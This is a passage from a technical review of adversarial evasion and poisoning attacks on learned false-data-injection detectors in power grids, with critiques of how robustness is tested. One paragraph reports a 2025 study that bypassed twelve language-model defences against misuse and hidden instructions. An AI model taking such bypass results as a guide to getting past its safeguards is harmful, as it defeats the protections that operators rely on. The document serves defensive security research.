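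Li and colleagues then tried three defences from image recognition, and none worked well. One of them, defensive distillation, trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first, which makes it less sensitive to small changes in its input. Distilled detectors caught between about 1% and 58% of the evasive attacks, and less than 30% in about two-thirds of the cases. The method is designed for attackers who have to keep their changes small, but an attacker who alters meter readings may not have to.

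Adversarial training, which adds evasive attacks to the training data, gave detection rates between 6% and 69% and lengthened training from 10 seconds to 650. The third defence was a separate network for recognising evasive inputs, and its training never converged. With photographs, such a network can detect the patterns an attacker adds, because natural photographs don't contain them. An evasive injection on a grid has no such distinguishing pattern, because it obeys the same equations as other stealthy injections.

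These attackers often had to change their planned injection substantially to evade the detector. On average, the norm of the adjustment was 48% to 97% of the norm of the full false-data vector that got through. The adjusted injection may still satisfy an attacker who wants any large error in the estimate, but it may no longer hide an overload on a particular line.

In *LESSON*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2024) attacked detectors that also locate the false data. Such a detector has many outputs, and a change that removes one alarm can disturb the others. The attacker again knows the grid and the detector, and alters the estimated state within preset limits in a way that leaves the DC residual unchanged. Tian and colleagues tested four versions of the attack, which differ in the estimation error and the detector output that the attacker wants. On the 118-bus system, all four succeeded every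 time. On the 14- and 30-bus systems, the hardest version succeeded in over 60% of cases and most of the others in nearly all. Larger injections were harder to hide because hiding them required adjustments that often exceeded the limits.

### Past measurements but no grid model

An attacker who lacks the network model can train a neural network on old measurements and use it to generate false ones. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* tests three such attacks on AC versions of the 14- and 118-bus systems. The attacker can replace every reading the substations send, 68 on the smaller grid and 591 on the larger. The residual test caught 1% to 5% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of about 4.5%, so it did no better than chance.

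The paper also tested three classifiers trained only on classical injections, which shifted one or two state variables by 5%. The table shows F1 scores, and its last column covers three attacks on two grids.

| Classifier | Classical injections | Attacks generated by neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.00 on all six |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 | 0.00 on four, 0.63 and 0.68 on the other two |
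| Boosted decision trees | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

Only the neural network scored zero throughout. A detector that scores 0.96 or more on classical injections must raise few false alarms. If both tests used the same normal snapshots, and as many of them as attacks, the decision trees caught roughly 35% to 57% of the generated attacks.

None of these classifiers had been trained on generated attacks, and the attacker did not design the attacks against them. The experiment therefore shows how poorly a detector may perform on an unfamiliar kind of attack, not how much it degrades under deliberate evasion. The harm from the attacks is also uncertain. One of the three replaces the readings with a neural network's reconstruction of them, so a perfect reconstruction would leave the readings unchanged and do no harm. On the 14-bus grid, this attack changed the estimate more than it changed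 the readings, but the paper does not establish whether the error would change the dispatch.

Islam and colleagues trained their detectors on labelled examples of the attack, which gave them a better chance of catching it. Their 300-bus grid has sensors at 87 buses, and the attacker can read and alter those at 9, 26, 52 or all 87. They set the alarm thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 5% and measured a rate of 5.4%. The evasion rate averaged 84% and varied little with the attacker's access. It was 82% with nine buses, 89% with 52 and 78% with all 87, where the attack also distorted the estimated loads the most.

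The best of the ten detectors, a graph transformer that also receives measures of AC consistency, caught 26% of these attacks but at least 87% of each of the seven other kinds in the study. The chi-squared residual test caught about 17%. Even if no attack was caught by both a detector and the residual test, at least 68% must have passed both, on average across the ten detectors. Training may have helped so little because the detectors had to learn eight kinds of attack at once, and a detector trained mainly on this one might do better.

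The two studies test the same published attack generator, RL-GAN, and get nearly opposite results. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures*, the neural classifier had not been trained on RL-GAN attacks and missed almost all of them. Islam and colleagues trained their detectors on examples of the attacks, and these detectors caught 88% of them when the attacker controlled every sensor. When the attacker controlled only some sensors, the residual test caught every attack, because RL-GAN generates readings for all the sensors at once, and the portion the attacker could inject did not match the real readings from the rest. A claim that an attack "evades learned detectors" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what data the detectors were trained on and which sensors the attacker controlled.

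### Past outputs but no live queries

Ren and colleagues studied a detector that identifies which transmission lines an attacker has damaged or disconnected in one area. The attacker blocks measurements from that area, so the detector has to use the remaining ones. To mislead the detector, the attacker also falsifies a few readings from neighbouring buses. The attacker uses the detector's past outputs to train a surrogate, a model that imitates the detector. The surrogate agreed with the real detector on 88% to 89% of lines.

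The attacker could alter at most nine values, each by up to a quarter. The table compares the designed changes with random ones on the DC model under the same limits.

| Grid | Changes to readings | Damaged lines missed | Intact lines flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-bus | None | 29.8% | 5.2% | 0.77 |
| 30-bus | Random | 29.3% | 17.7% | 0.72 |
| 30-bus | Designed | 44.3% | 49.6% | 0.52 |
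| 118-bus | None | 25.3% | 30.0% | 0.75 |
| 118-bus | Random | 26.1% | 34.9% | 0.71 |
| 118-bus | Designed | 33.3% | 42.0% | 0.63 |

The false-alarm rate rose along with the missed detections, so these figures do not measure degradation at a fixed false-alarm rate. On the 30-bus grid, false alarms account for most of the degradation. If a detector flags half of the intact lines, operators can see that it is failing, but they still do not know where to send repair crews.

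Even without false data, the detector missed more than a quarter of damaged lines. Among the cases where it had found every damaged line, the designed attack hid at least one in 74% on the 30-bus grid and 46% on the 118-bus grid. Random changes did so in about 25% on both. Studies that report only the designed attack's success rate therefore overstate how much the attack's design contributes.

### Poisoned training data

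Much of the work on poisoning concerns electricity theft, where customers tamper with their meters so that the meters record less electricity than was used. A utility trains its detector on consumption records labelled honest or fraudulent, and a poisoning attack puts false labels on some of them. Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues found in *Robust Electricity Theft Detection Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Smart Grids* (2021) that false labels could lower the detection rate by up to 17%. The attacks weakened detectors trained on many customers' records slightly less than detectors trained on one customer's.

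That is far less than the losses from evasion in the experiments above, but the two are hard to compare because poisoning keeps affecting decisions without further work from the attacker. In theft detection, unlike in state estimation, the suspects themselves supply the readings, so they can tamper with part of the training data without any intrusion, although changing the utility's labels does require one.

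### Do physical constraints prevent evasion?

The choice of attack mainly explains why the conclusion of Zografopoulos and colleagues seems to contradict the successful attacks. They conclude that the attack cannot be both effective and stealthy, but they base this on the comparison with image classifiers described earlier, which used the fast gradient sign method. The attacks that they report as evading both checks build on a stronger method by Carlini and Wagner. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, by two of the report's contributors, Yexiang Chen and Subhash Lakshminarayana, takes such attacks as its starting point.

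The gradient sign method fails because nothing in it keeps its changes to the readings out of the residual. In the 118-bus AC set-up of *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures*, 591 readings depend on 235 state variables. If an attacker changes the readings slightly in a random direction, about 60% of the change (356/591 of its squared length, after scaling each reading by its meter error) ends up in the residual. A sign-based change is not random, so its share may differ. If the attacker instead chooses a false state and calculates the readings that belong to it, none of the change ends up in the residual. This limits the attacker to 235 of the 591 dimensions, which still appear to be more than enough to fool a neural network.

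| Study | Grid model | Treatment of the physics | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zografopoulos and colleagues, gradient sign method | Not comparable | Ignored in the search, then checked by the residual test | Residual alarm before the attack becomes effective |
| Li and colleagues | DC | Every change leaves the residual unchanged | 81% to 99% evade the detector |
| Tian and colleagues | DC | Changes to the state, within limits | Over 60% to 100% succeed |
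| Islam and colleagues | AC | Approximate relations learned from past data | 84% evade the detector, 83% the residual test |
| Ren and colleagues | DC | Limits on the number and size of changes only | A damaged line hidden in 46% to 74% of cases |

In two of the DC studies, the attacks are designed to preserve the residual, so the residual test catches nothing extra. An AC estimator would probably catch some of these attacks, for the reasons given earlier. Tian and colleagues expect AC estimators to have similar weaknesses but left them to later work. Islam and colleagues provide better evidence of such weaknesses, since their residual test uses the full AC equations and still catches only one attack in six. Their attacker had to learn the physics from data, and one with an exact model could leave even less trace. Xiao and Weng argue that the blind spot exists whatever the attacker knows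 about the network.

Ren and colleagues' attack belongs in a separate category because it limits how many readings are altered and by how much, but does not require the altered readings to satisfy the power-flow equations. They suggest consistency checks as a countermeasure. A residual test might stop some of these attacks, so their success is weak evidence that an attack can evade detection while satisfying those equations.

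The physical constraints seem to weaken hidden attacks without preventing them, in line with the tradeoff between evasion and remaining effect that Zografopoulos and colleagues describe. Tian and colleagues had more trouble hiding large injections than small ones, and Li and colleagues' attacks changed a great deal before they evaded the detector. These papers measure the remaining effect as an error in the estimate or as misplaced load, not as an overload, so it is hard to tell how much weaker the attacks become.

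### Signs of a weak attack

If a detector survives a simulated attack, either the detector is robust or the search for inputs that fool it was poor. Researchers in image recognition repeatedly mistook the failure of a poor search for evidence that a model was robust. Defensive distillation, for example, looked very effective when it appeared in 2016, but Carlini and Wagner broke it a year later with a better search.

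A common cause is a hidden gradient. Most searches follow the gradient towards an evasive input. Some defences flatten the gradient or make it erratic, so the search stalls even though evasive inputs still exist nearby. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences and found that seven depended on this effect. They broke six completely and the seventh partly. One of the broken defences resized and padded images at random, and they defeated it by averaging the gradient over many random versions. Li and colleagues propose a similar defence for grids, which pads the meter readings at random. Their analysis assumes an attacker who works out a change for one padding at a time, which is a weaker attack than averaging over many.

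Testing a defence with an adaptive attack doesn't guarantee a good test either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen defences, most of which their inventors had already tested with adaptive attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same problem with language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They bypassed twelve defences against misuse and hidden instructions, most of them more than 90% of the time. The papers that proposed these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, often because they tested against a fixed set of known attacks.

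Ren and colleagues' results show that a tester who relies on a fixed surrogate can underestimate a detector's worst case. On the 30-bus grid, a search that took one step along the surrogate's gradient hid a damaged line in 66% of cases, while a search that took many smaller steps did so in only 53%. The extra steps probably improved the attack against the surrogate by exploiting peculiarities that the real detector does not share. The surrogate-based attack also hardly improved when the attacker could alter 15 values instead of 12, lowering F1 by 0.261 in both cases. Attacks that used live queries kept improving, lowering F1 by 0.31, so the levelling-off was a limit of the surrogate.

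With nine values, however, the attackers with live queries did less damage than the attacker without any. An attacker with access to the detector can always ignore its answers, so extra access cannot make the best possible attack worse. When an attacker with more access does less damage, its search was too weak. Tian and colleagues also found that the success rate of some of their attacks fell rapidly to zero with unsuitable search settings, although better settings succeeded on the same grid and detector. A tester who had tried only the unsuitable settings would have reported that the detector was robust.

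Another useful check is to remove the perturbation budget. An attacker who may change the false readings by any amount and has no goal to preserve can always evade the detector by restoring the true readings. Li and colleagues set no limit on the size of the change, so a perfect search would have brought the detection rate down to about the false-alarm rate. Their adversarially trained detectors still caught up to 69% of the attacks. They stopped the search after a set number of steps, reasoning that the attack has to finish before the next readings arrive, typically within two to four seconds. That may be fair for an attacker who computes everything on the spot, but not for one who prepares for months. The 69% reflects the early stop and is not evidence that adversarial training would withstand a better search.

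The last sign is a defence that the attacker ignores. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures* found that readings generated by neural networks contain too little noise, with a typical weighted squared residual 4 to 44 times smaller than normal. A test that also flags unusually small residuals caught 89% to 99% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. The attackers did not know about this test, and the paper treats attackers who adapt to it as out of scope. It did check whether training the generator for less time would help, and found no amount of training that reliably evaded both the lower and the upper threshold. But this is a crude way to adapt, and an attacker who aimed for a normal-sized residual from the start might do considerably better. The 89% to 99% should therefore not count as a worst-case detection rate.

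For the same reason, the estimate for Islam and colleagues' attack should be higher. Its generator had no access to the detectors or their outputs, and the attacks were final before the evaluation began. An attacker with a copy of the detector could discard the 16% of attempts that fail and search for replacements.

### What benchmark grids cannot show

All the experiments with a named grid used published models of 14 to 300 buses. The 14-, 30- and 118-bus models represent parts of the American Midwest's network in the early 1960s, before it had wind farms, solar panels or batteries. The original 118-bus data lack line ratings, so any finding about overloads on that grid depends on ratings that researchers added later.

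The loads are at least partly artificial. Islam and colleagues took a year of hourly demand from PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, and divided it among the 300-bus system's loads using invented profiles for homes, shops and factories. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures* scaled load records from Texas to its two grids and spread them over the buses in proportion. If every bus keeps a nearly fixed share of the total, the normal states lie close to a single curve determined by total demand. A detector can then spot almost any unusual distribution of load, which helps explain F1 scores near 1 on classical injections, but an attack generator can learn the curve just as easily. Real loads vary more independently, which would make both detection and attack harder, and the benchmark can't show which would suffer more.

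Detection rates also depend on meter noise. Errors are usually assumed to follow a normal distribution and to be independent from meter to meter. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures* tested the two-sided residual test against the same kind of attack under different noise assumptions. The detection rate fell from 99.8% under the usual assumption to 70.4% with correlated errors, and to 75.6% with a distribution that produces more extreme errors. Real meters have drifting calibrations and shared sources of error, so a utility would have to measure its own noise before relying on these figures.

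Islam and colleagues kept the network and the meters fixed, which is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the attacker's access. But a working grid changes with every maintenance outage. A detector trained on one configuration may raise false alarms in the next, and if operators respond by raising its threshold, it will miss more attacks than it did on the benchmark. False-alarm rates of 1% to 5% on data from a fixed network are therefore probably optimistic.

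The benchmark cases also list buses and lines but no communication network, so they don't show which readings pass through the same gateway or which links have authentication. Li and colleagues chose the 75 to 90 compromised readings at random from across the grid. A real intruder would more likely control all the readings from only a few substations, and may have more stealthy injections available than a random selection would allow, or none.

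## One detector under increasingly strong attackers

In November 2026, Hoque and colleagues published a study testing similar detectors without an attacker, against increasingly strong attackers, and with several defences. Their main detector is a random forest of 300 decision trees, each of which compares the inputs with a sequence of thresholds and votes for a label. The study uses neural networks as detectors only in the tests without an attacker. All the evasion results are for forests, so a utility with a neural network should treat them as an illustration of the method, not an estimate for its own detector.

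| Data | Source | Detectors | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired traffic and measurements | Laboratory testbed | Random forest, plus five other models without an attacker | A model of the grid |
| Telecontrol traffic (IEC 60870-5-104) | Real and virtual devices | Random forest | Physical measurements |
| 14-bus grid, DC model | Simulation | Random forests | Real traffic |
| 14- and 118-bus grids, AC model | Simulation | Two statistical tests | Traffic of any kind |

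None of these combines real traffic with a known grid, so the study tests the network and physical layers together only on data where nobody can construct a physically consistent attack.

The paired data come from *Cyber-Physical Fusion for GNN-Based Attack Detection in Smart Power Grids* by Sweeten, Elshazly and colleagues (2025). Their testbed runs a benchmark grid on a real-time simulator and uses software containers to emulate controllers, routers and operator screens. They recorded normal operation and five attacks: a back door, password guessing, false data injection, ransomware and a reverse shell (remote command access). Four of the five attacks also open circuit breakers. The false data injection is one of these, so it is far from stealthy.

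Hoque and colleagues group the recordings into half-second windows and keep those with both traffic and measurements. That leaves 1,529 windows, less than 13 minutes of data, which is too little for any detector to learn the daily cycle of a grid. Under three minutes of that data are normal operation.

### Testing in time order

The forest reaches a macro-F1 of 0.96 when windows are shuffled randomly between training and testing. The training data then usually contain a window recorded half a second before or after each test window. The two are nearly identical, so the detector can score well by memorising training windows. Keeping neighbouring windows together in blocks lowers the score to 0.93.

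Rolling-origin evaluation also keeps the data in time order. It trains the forest on everything up to some point in each recording, tests it on the next 15%, then moves the point forward and repeats. Over eight such tests, the forest's scores averaged 0.88 and ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. The test periods overlap, so the eight scores are not independent. In a separate test on the last quarter of each recording, the forest scored 0.80.

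| Model | Shuffled | In time order | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Neural network, one window | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Neural network, five consecutive windows | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

Every model loses accuracy, and the network that reads five windows at once loses the most. After shuffling, its training examples can contain some of the same windows as a test example. Someone choosing a detector by the shuffled scores would have picked this network, although in time order it is no better than the forest. A graph neural network, which Hoque and colleagues included as a control, fell from 0.83 to 0.70 on the last quarter of the data.

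They attribute most of the forest's fall to drift, meaning changes in conditions after training. But their recordings last only minutes, so the figures provide little evidence about drift over a season, which could easily be worse.

*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data for industrial control systems, found that randomly splitting data into training and test sets is a recurring weakness in the field. It also warns that even when the data are split by time, information can leak if windows overlap the boundary between the sets, or if researchers scale the inputs using all the data or set the alarm threshold on the test data.

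### One recording per attack

Sweeten and colleagues recorded each attack separately, so a detector can score well by recognising the recording. Testing in time order does not prevent this, as Hoque and colleagues acknowledge, because the training and test windows for each attack still come from the same recording. The forest's two most important inputs are the number of packets in a window and their total length, and both could reflect how busy the testbed was that day.

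Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection*, measured this effect on a different testbed, which controls a simulated chemical reactor. They used a 52-hour normal recording and a 21-hour recording with attacks. Even in data from before the first attack, detectors reading network and computer activity separated the two recordings with an AUC of 0.944 to 0.998. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random attacked window a higher score than a random normal one, and 0.5 is chance.

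Ozbek and colleagues then compared the attacked windows with quiet periods from the same recording. The AUC fell by 0.15 to 0.54, depending on the data source and the window length. The ranking of the sources also reversed, with physical measurements now performing better than network traffic, which had looked like the best single source. Some of the fall may have other causes, since a quiet period after an attack can still contain the attack's effects. On a second data set the differences were much smaller and sometimes changed sign.

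This check requires quiet periods within the attack recordings, which the data of Sweeten and colleagues may not contain. Both 0.96 and 0.88 are probably too optimistic, and without the check we don't know by how much.

### Four attackers with the same budget

The evasion tests on the paired data use the budget mentioned earlier, a tenth of each input's standard deviation. Random search tries changes at random. The transferred-gradient attacker trains a neural network as a surrogate, uses its gradient to find changes, and applies them against the forest. The adaptive attacker queries the forest itself and adjusts its changes based on the outputs. These three can alter only the 22 physical inputs, while a fourth attacker, also adaptive, can alter the 12 traffic inputs too.

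| Attacker | Macro-F1, original forest | Macro-F1 after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | not reported with these results |
| Random search | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Transferred gradients | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Adaptive | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Adaptive, with traffic inputs | 0.34 | 0.55 |

The gradient-based attack did no better than random guessing. A forest's output jumps when an input crosses a threshold and is flat everywhere else, so it has no gradient to follow, and the surrogate's gradient didn't help much. A tester who stopped after two attacks would have seen similar results, both near 0.80, and might have concluded that this was the worst case.

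These scores can't be converted into detection rates because macro-F1 here covers six classes. It falls when the forest mistakes a back door for ransomware, even though an operator would still get an alarm. The drop to 0.34 shows that the labels have become unreliable.

Because the changes ignore the physics, the drops in score are lower bounds on the worst damage within this artificial budget, not on the damage from feasible attacks. The large effect of the traffic inputs may also be partly an artifact of the recordings. If the forest identifies recordings by their packet counts, changing those counts will confuse it, even if a detector trained on better data would not rely on them.

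All of these attacks start from the score of 0.96 on shuffled data, so the study does not measure an attacker who acts after conditions have drifted. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) provides some evidence from ordinary network traffic. Switching from random to time-ordered splits lowered a random forest's worst-case robustness score only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.985, but lowered a convolutional neural network's from 0.909 to 0.803. A utility that uses a neural network would therefore be unwise to measure robustness on shuffled data.

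Adversarial training recovers about half of the score lost to the adaptive attacker, and about a third of the loss when the attacker also controls the traffic inputs. Randomized smoothing raises the score under the adaptive attack from 0.67 to 0.80. That score is measured rather than certified, so a search that accounted for the smoothing noise might lower it again.

Hoque and colleagues attribute a false-alarm rate of 9.1% to smoothing, or one alarm for every eleven normal windows. At two windows a second, that would be nearly 16,000 false alarms a day, unless the software merged consecutive alarms. It is unclear how much of that rate is due to smoothing, because the unsmoothed forest labelled only 91% of normal windows correctly on shuffled data, which already implies a false-alarm rate of about 9%. Whatever the cause, the rate is too high for any control room to use the detector at this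 setting.

### An attack that obeys the power-flow equations

For the 14-bus grid, Hoque and colleagues trained a new forest on 1,200 normal and 1,200 attacked sets of readings. The attacker now makes stealthy injections in the DC model and can shift the grid's estimated state only within set limits. An evolutionary search looks for the shift that the forest rates as most normal. It generates random variants, keeps the best one and repeats this eight times with smaller and smaller changes.

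The search lowered the forest's macro-F1 from 0.97 to 0.33. A detector that labels everything normal scores exactly one third when the two classes are equally common, so the forest must have missed almost every attack. The starting score is slightly high, since fifteen repeated splits of the data gave scores between 0.935 and 0.960, but the difference is small compared with the drop.

A second version of the test is more informative because the attacker has to keep a chosen error in the estimated state and can adjust only the rest. In this version, which also has some lines without meters, the detection rate fell to 26%. Hoque and colleagues report the forest's performance on ordinary attacks only as a macro-F1 of 0.89. If the two classes were equally common in the test, the detection rate on ordinary attacks was at least 78%, so it fell by about 52 to 74 percentage points. The false-alarm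 rate does not change because the attack leaves normal readings alone.

Retraining the detector on physically feasible attacks, including some that the search had found, raised the detection rate to 53% but lowered the ordinary macro-F1 from 0.89 to 0.84. This worked better than adversarial training that ignored physical constraints, but the attacker still succeeded almost half the time.

Both detection rates come from attacks that are feasible in the DC model, so they give lower bounds on the worst degradation of these forests on this grid. The search ran for only eight rounds, and a longer one could well find stronger attacks. The bounds may not carry over to an AC estimator. In a separate experiment, the AC residual test kept flagging attacks designed with the DC model until the attacker knew roughly half or more of the network.

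Hoque and colleagues also propose that the detector refer uncertain cases to a person. On the paired data, setting aside the 20% of windows with the least confident labels removed 88% of the errors. At two windows a second, though, that would leave about 35,000 windows a day for people to review. The errors removed were also ordinary ones, whereas the evolutionary search is designed to find attacks that the forest confidently labels normal, and the detector would not refer those.

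### What each data source can reveal

Hoque and colleagues trained detectors on three kinds of attack in the 14-bus DC simulation to separate the limits of the data from weaknesses of the model. A structural attack disturbs the message traffic but not the measurements. A naive value attack changes readings without regard to the power-flow equations, while a stealthy injection changes them in a way that satisfies the equations. The table gives detection rates at a false-alarm rate of about 6%.

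| Data available to the detector | Structural attack | Naive value attack | Stealthy injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic features | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Residuals | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

A detector whose detection rate equals its false-alarm rate does no better than chance. Combining the sources therefore catches attacks that are detectable in either one, but it misses the stealthy injection, which is detectable in neither. The traffic in this experiment is simulated, with the structural attack written directly into its features, so the perfect score in that column is unsurprising.

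Partial knowledge of the grid can make an attacker easier to catch. When the simulated attacker could make only part of an injection consistent, the attack was large but also left a large residual. Detection became harder only as the attacker approached full knowledge.

According to the study's abstract, stealthy injection defeats all three views, yet the forest in the previous experiment caught most stealthy injections until the attacker began to evade it. The results differ because the detectors had different inputs. The forest was given the measurements, so it could learn which grid states were unusual. The detectors in the table were given only residuals, from which the estimator has removed the state. The 6% therefore reflects a limit of residuals and traffic features, and adding the estimated state to the inputs would overcome this limit.

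The tests on telecontrol traffic used recordings from *ICS Dataset for Smart Grid Anomaly Detection* by Matoušek, Ryšavý and Grofčík. These recordings contain message headers but not the reported values. The detector caught 98% of the windows in which an attacker blocked reports and 87% of those with replayed messages. It caught 35% when the attacker intercepted and altered traffic between two devices, 32% when the attacker impersonated a device, and 11% for simple changes of value.

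Headers may show signs of the intrusion even though they do not contain the falsified values. The 35% detection rate is far above the 2.4% false-alarm rate, presumably because intercepting messages disturbs their timing or number. Hoque and colleagues also tried a model of which commands normally occur and how often. None of the attacks introduced a new type of command, and only interception made the mix of commands noticeably less typical. A careful intruder could probably avoid leaving these traces, so a utility should not rely on the 35% detection rate.

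### Slow ramps on the 14- and 118-bus grids

The remaining experiments use a full AC estimator to test whether the sequence of estimated states reveals an attack that the residual test misses. On the 14-bus grid, a stealthy injection shifted one angle by 4 degrees and left the residual statistics unchanged. Hoque and colleagues compare two tests that might detect the shift, neither of which uses a neural network.

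The temporal test forecasts the next value of an angle from its recent level and trend, and applies a cumulative-sum test to the forecast errors. It reacts to sudden changes, but if an attacker introduces the false angle slowly, the forecast begins to include the false trend and the errors shrink back to the level of ordinary noise.

The manifold test instead learns which combinations of angles and voltages occur together. Suppose that in normal operation the second of two angles is always twice the first, as in the state (5, 10). If an attacker raises the second angle by 1, the new state (5, 11) is 0.45 away from the line of normal states, whether the change took one step or a hundred. The real test uses principal component analysis to find the few directions in which normal states vary most. Hoque and colleagues used 6 directions for the 27 state variables of the 14-bus grid and 8 for the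 235 of the 118-bus grid, chosen using only normal data.

Both tests were set to raise a false alarm in about 5% of normal runs. An attacker then increased the false angle at a constant rate, with 50 trials for each rate.

| Degrees per step | 14-bus, temporal | 14-bus, manifold | 118-bus, temporal | 118-bus, manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
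| 0.05 | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

On the larger grid, the manifold test also raised fewer false alarms than the temporal test, so its advantage is real. Combining the two tests did not help there. At the slowest rate, the combined test caught 40%, less than the manifold test alone. Its threshold has to allow for false alarms from both tests.

The manifold test ignores an attack's speed, so it is odd that it fails against the slowest one. The likely reason is that runs on the 118-bus grid last only 40 steps, so at 0.02 degrees per step the false angle never exceeds 0.8 degrees, which may be too small to detect. Hoque and colleagues suggest something similar but have not measured how large a shift the test needs on this grid. A longer run would settle the question. If they are right, a slow attacker can keep evading the manifold test only by stopping at a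 small error.

The effect of a small angle error depends on the line. On the 14-bus grid, the manifold test always detected a sudden, lasting shift of 0.25 degrees and detected one of 0.10 degrees half the time. In the DC model, a line's flow is the angle difference divided by the line's reactance. For a reactance of 0.05 per unit on a 100 MW base, those shifts make the calculated flow wrong by about 9 MW and 3.5 MW, which would rarely be enough to overload a line with any margin.

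This is encouraging, but the attacker here changes only one angle and does not try to fit the normal pattern. In the two-angle example, adding (0.5, 1) instead of (0, 1) produces the same error in the second angle and stays exactly on the line. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who coordinates changes at several buses can evade the test this way, and they leave such attacks to future work. They calculate that 89% of the squared length of their single-angle attack lies outside the normal directions, and infer that an attacker cannot hide it without giving up the target.

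But if 11% of the squared length lies within the normal directions, an attacker can move along those directions until the target angle has the desired error. The whole shift must then be about three times as long (1/√0.11), measured in standard deviations of each state variable, and it involves many more meters. That is a serious obstacle for an intruder in one substation, but not for the well-placed insider of a worst-case threat model. The 100% detection rates therefore describe one simple attack. The misses at 0.02 degrees per step are better evidence about the worst case, because they come from feasible attacks on an AC estimator. They indicate that, for an attacker satisfied with an error that small, the manifold test degrades by at least 52 points on the 118-bus grid, subject to the sampling error of 50 trials.

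### What an upper bound would have required

None of the study's results is an upper bound on degradation, because none comes with a proof. A proof might have been possible for the forests. Verification methods for neural networks do not directly apply to decision trees, but *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed how to verify the robustness of decision trees.

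Each outcome of a single tree corresponds to a box of inputs, because each comparison limits the range of only one input variable. A program can search the boxes with the wrong label for the nearest one, which gives the smallest change that fools the tree. In a forest, the attacker needs an input that lies in one box of every tree, with enough wrong votes among them. If every pair of these boxes overlaps, they all share a common point, so the program can check combinations pair by pair. Large forests can still have too many combinations for an exact answer, so for these Chen and colleagues compute a guaranteed limit on the votes an attacker can win.

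Their method verified 78% of test images against changes of up to 0.2 to every pixel, for a set of 200 trees that recognises handwritten digits. It took 12.6 seconds per image, and at that speed all 1,529 windows of the paired data would take between five and six hours. The result could be looser for the forest of Hoque and colleagues, because it has more trees and because Chen and colleagues had trained theirs to resist attack. It would also hold only for changes of up to a tenth of a standard deviation.

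The 14-bus forest is a better candidate for verification. Its inputs are meter readings, and the limits on the false state also limit how far each reading can move. An analyst could draw a box around all the readings the attacker can produce while keeping the chosen error, and verify the forest over that box. Because the box would ignore the links between readings, the proved detection rate might be far below 26%, or even zero. It would still hold against every attacker within the threat model.

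## Penetration tests on testbeds and at utilities

Hoque and colleagues had real traffic and grid models, but never both for the same grid. A physical testbed can supply both, because its engineers know every line of the grid they built and its devices exchange real messages. Testers can also use it to see whether anyone acts on an alarm. But physical tests are slow, and a careless one can disturb a working grid. Testers should therefore search for attacks in simulation and use hardware mainly to check the worst ones.

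### What hardware and operators add

Simulated attacks usually change all the chosen readings at once, but real readings travel in separate messages and arrive at slightly different times. Suppose an attacker adds the stealthy injection (0.5, 0.5, 1) to the readings (1, 1, 2) in the three-meter example. If the change to the third reading arrives one scan late, the control centre briefly has the readings (1.5, 1.5, 2). The residual is then about 0.58, which is above the threshold of 0.3, so the residual test raises an alarm.

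Delays can also help an attacker. Suppose the true state rises from 1 to 1.1 but the third reading is one scan old. The readings (1.1, 1.1, 2) then leave a residual of 0.12 even without an attack. A utility has to set its threshold high enough to tolerate such mismatches, which leaves more room for slightly inconsistent injections. A simulation with simultaneous readings shows neither effect.

Devices and protocols also change the data. Many devices report a value only when it has moved by more than a set amount, so a false value that grows smoothly inside the device can reach the control centre as a series of jumps, which a test for sudden changes might catch. Devices also round their readings. One that divides a 400 MW range into 4,096 steps reports in steps of about 0.1 MW, which erases any finer adjustment an attacker makes to fool the detector. An attacker who changes the data after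 it leaves the device avoids both effects, so the result depends on where in the network the threat model places the attacker.

The detector may run on a small substation computer. If it needs three seconds to score every two seconds of data, its detection delay keeps growing, even if its labels are accurate.

After a detector raises an alarm, operators still have to respond. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 61 of 100 attack episodes. The alarm software groups or suppresses some of these alarms and displays 55, and operators take the right action within 30 minutes in 40 episodes. The detection rate is 61%, but the utility responds in time to only 40% of attacks, and a better neural network would not help with the 21 attacks that were detected but not handled in time. Operators who know that a test is under way will probably do better than usual. Testers can reduce this effect by mixing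 attacks with equipment faults and uneventful shifts, without announcing which is which.

A hardware test should also include a detector that stops working, as FirstEnergy's alarm software did in 2003. In 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It asks operators to plan for the new failures that AI brings, including how to bypass or replace the AI system. Testers can switch off a detector unannounced in a training room and time how long operators take to notice.

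### A test sequence with stop conditions

CISA and its partners recommend that operators test an AI system first on infrastructure built for testing, then on more realistic non-production systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. NERC's *New Technology Enablement and Field Testing* (2024), a white paper on new technology in general, favours a similar order. It adds that limited production trials are often necessary because no laboratory fully reproduces a working grid. Neither document sets a pass mark. The table below applies the same order to a learned detector and adds conditions for stopping.

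| Step | What is real | What the attack team may change | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
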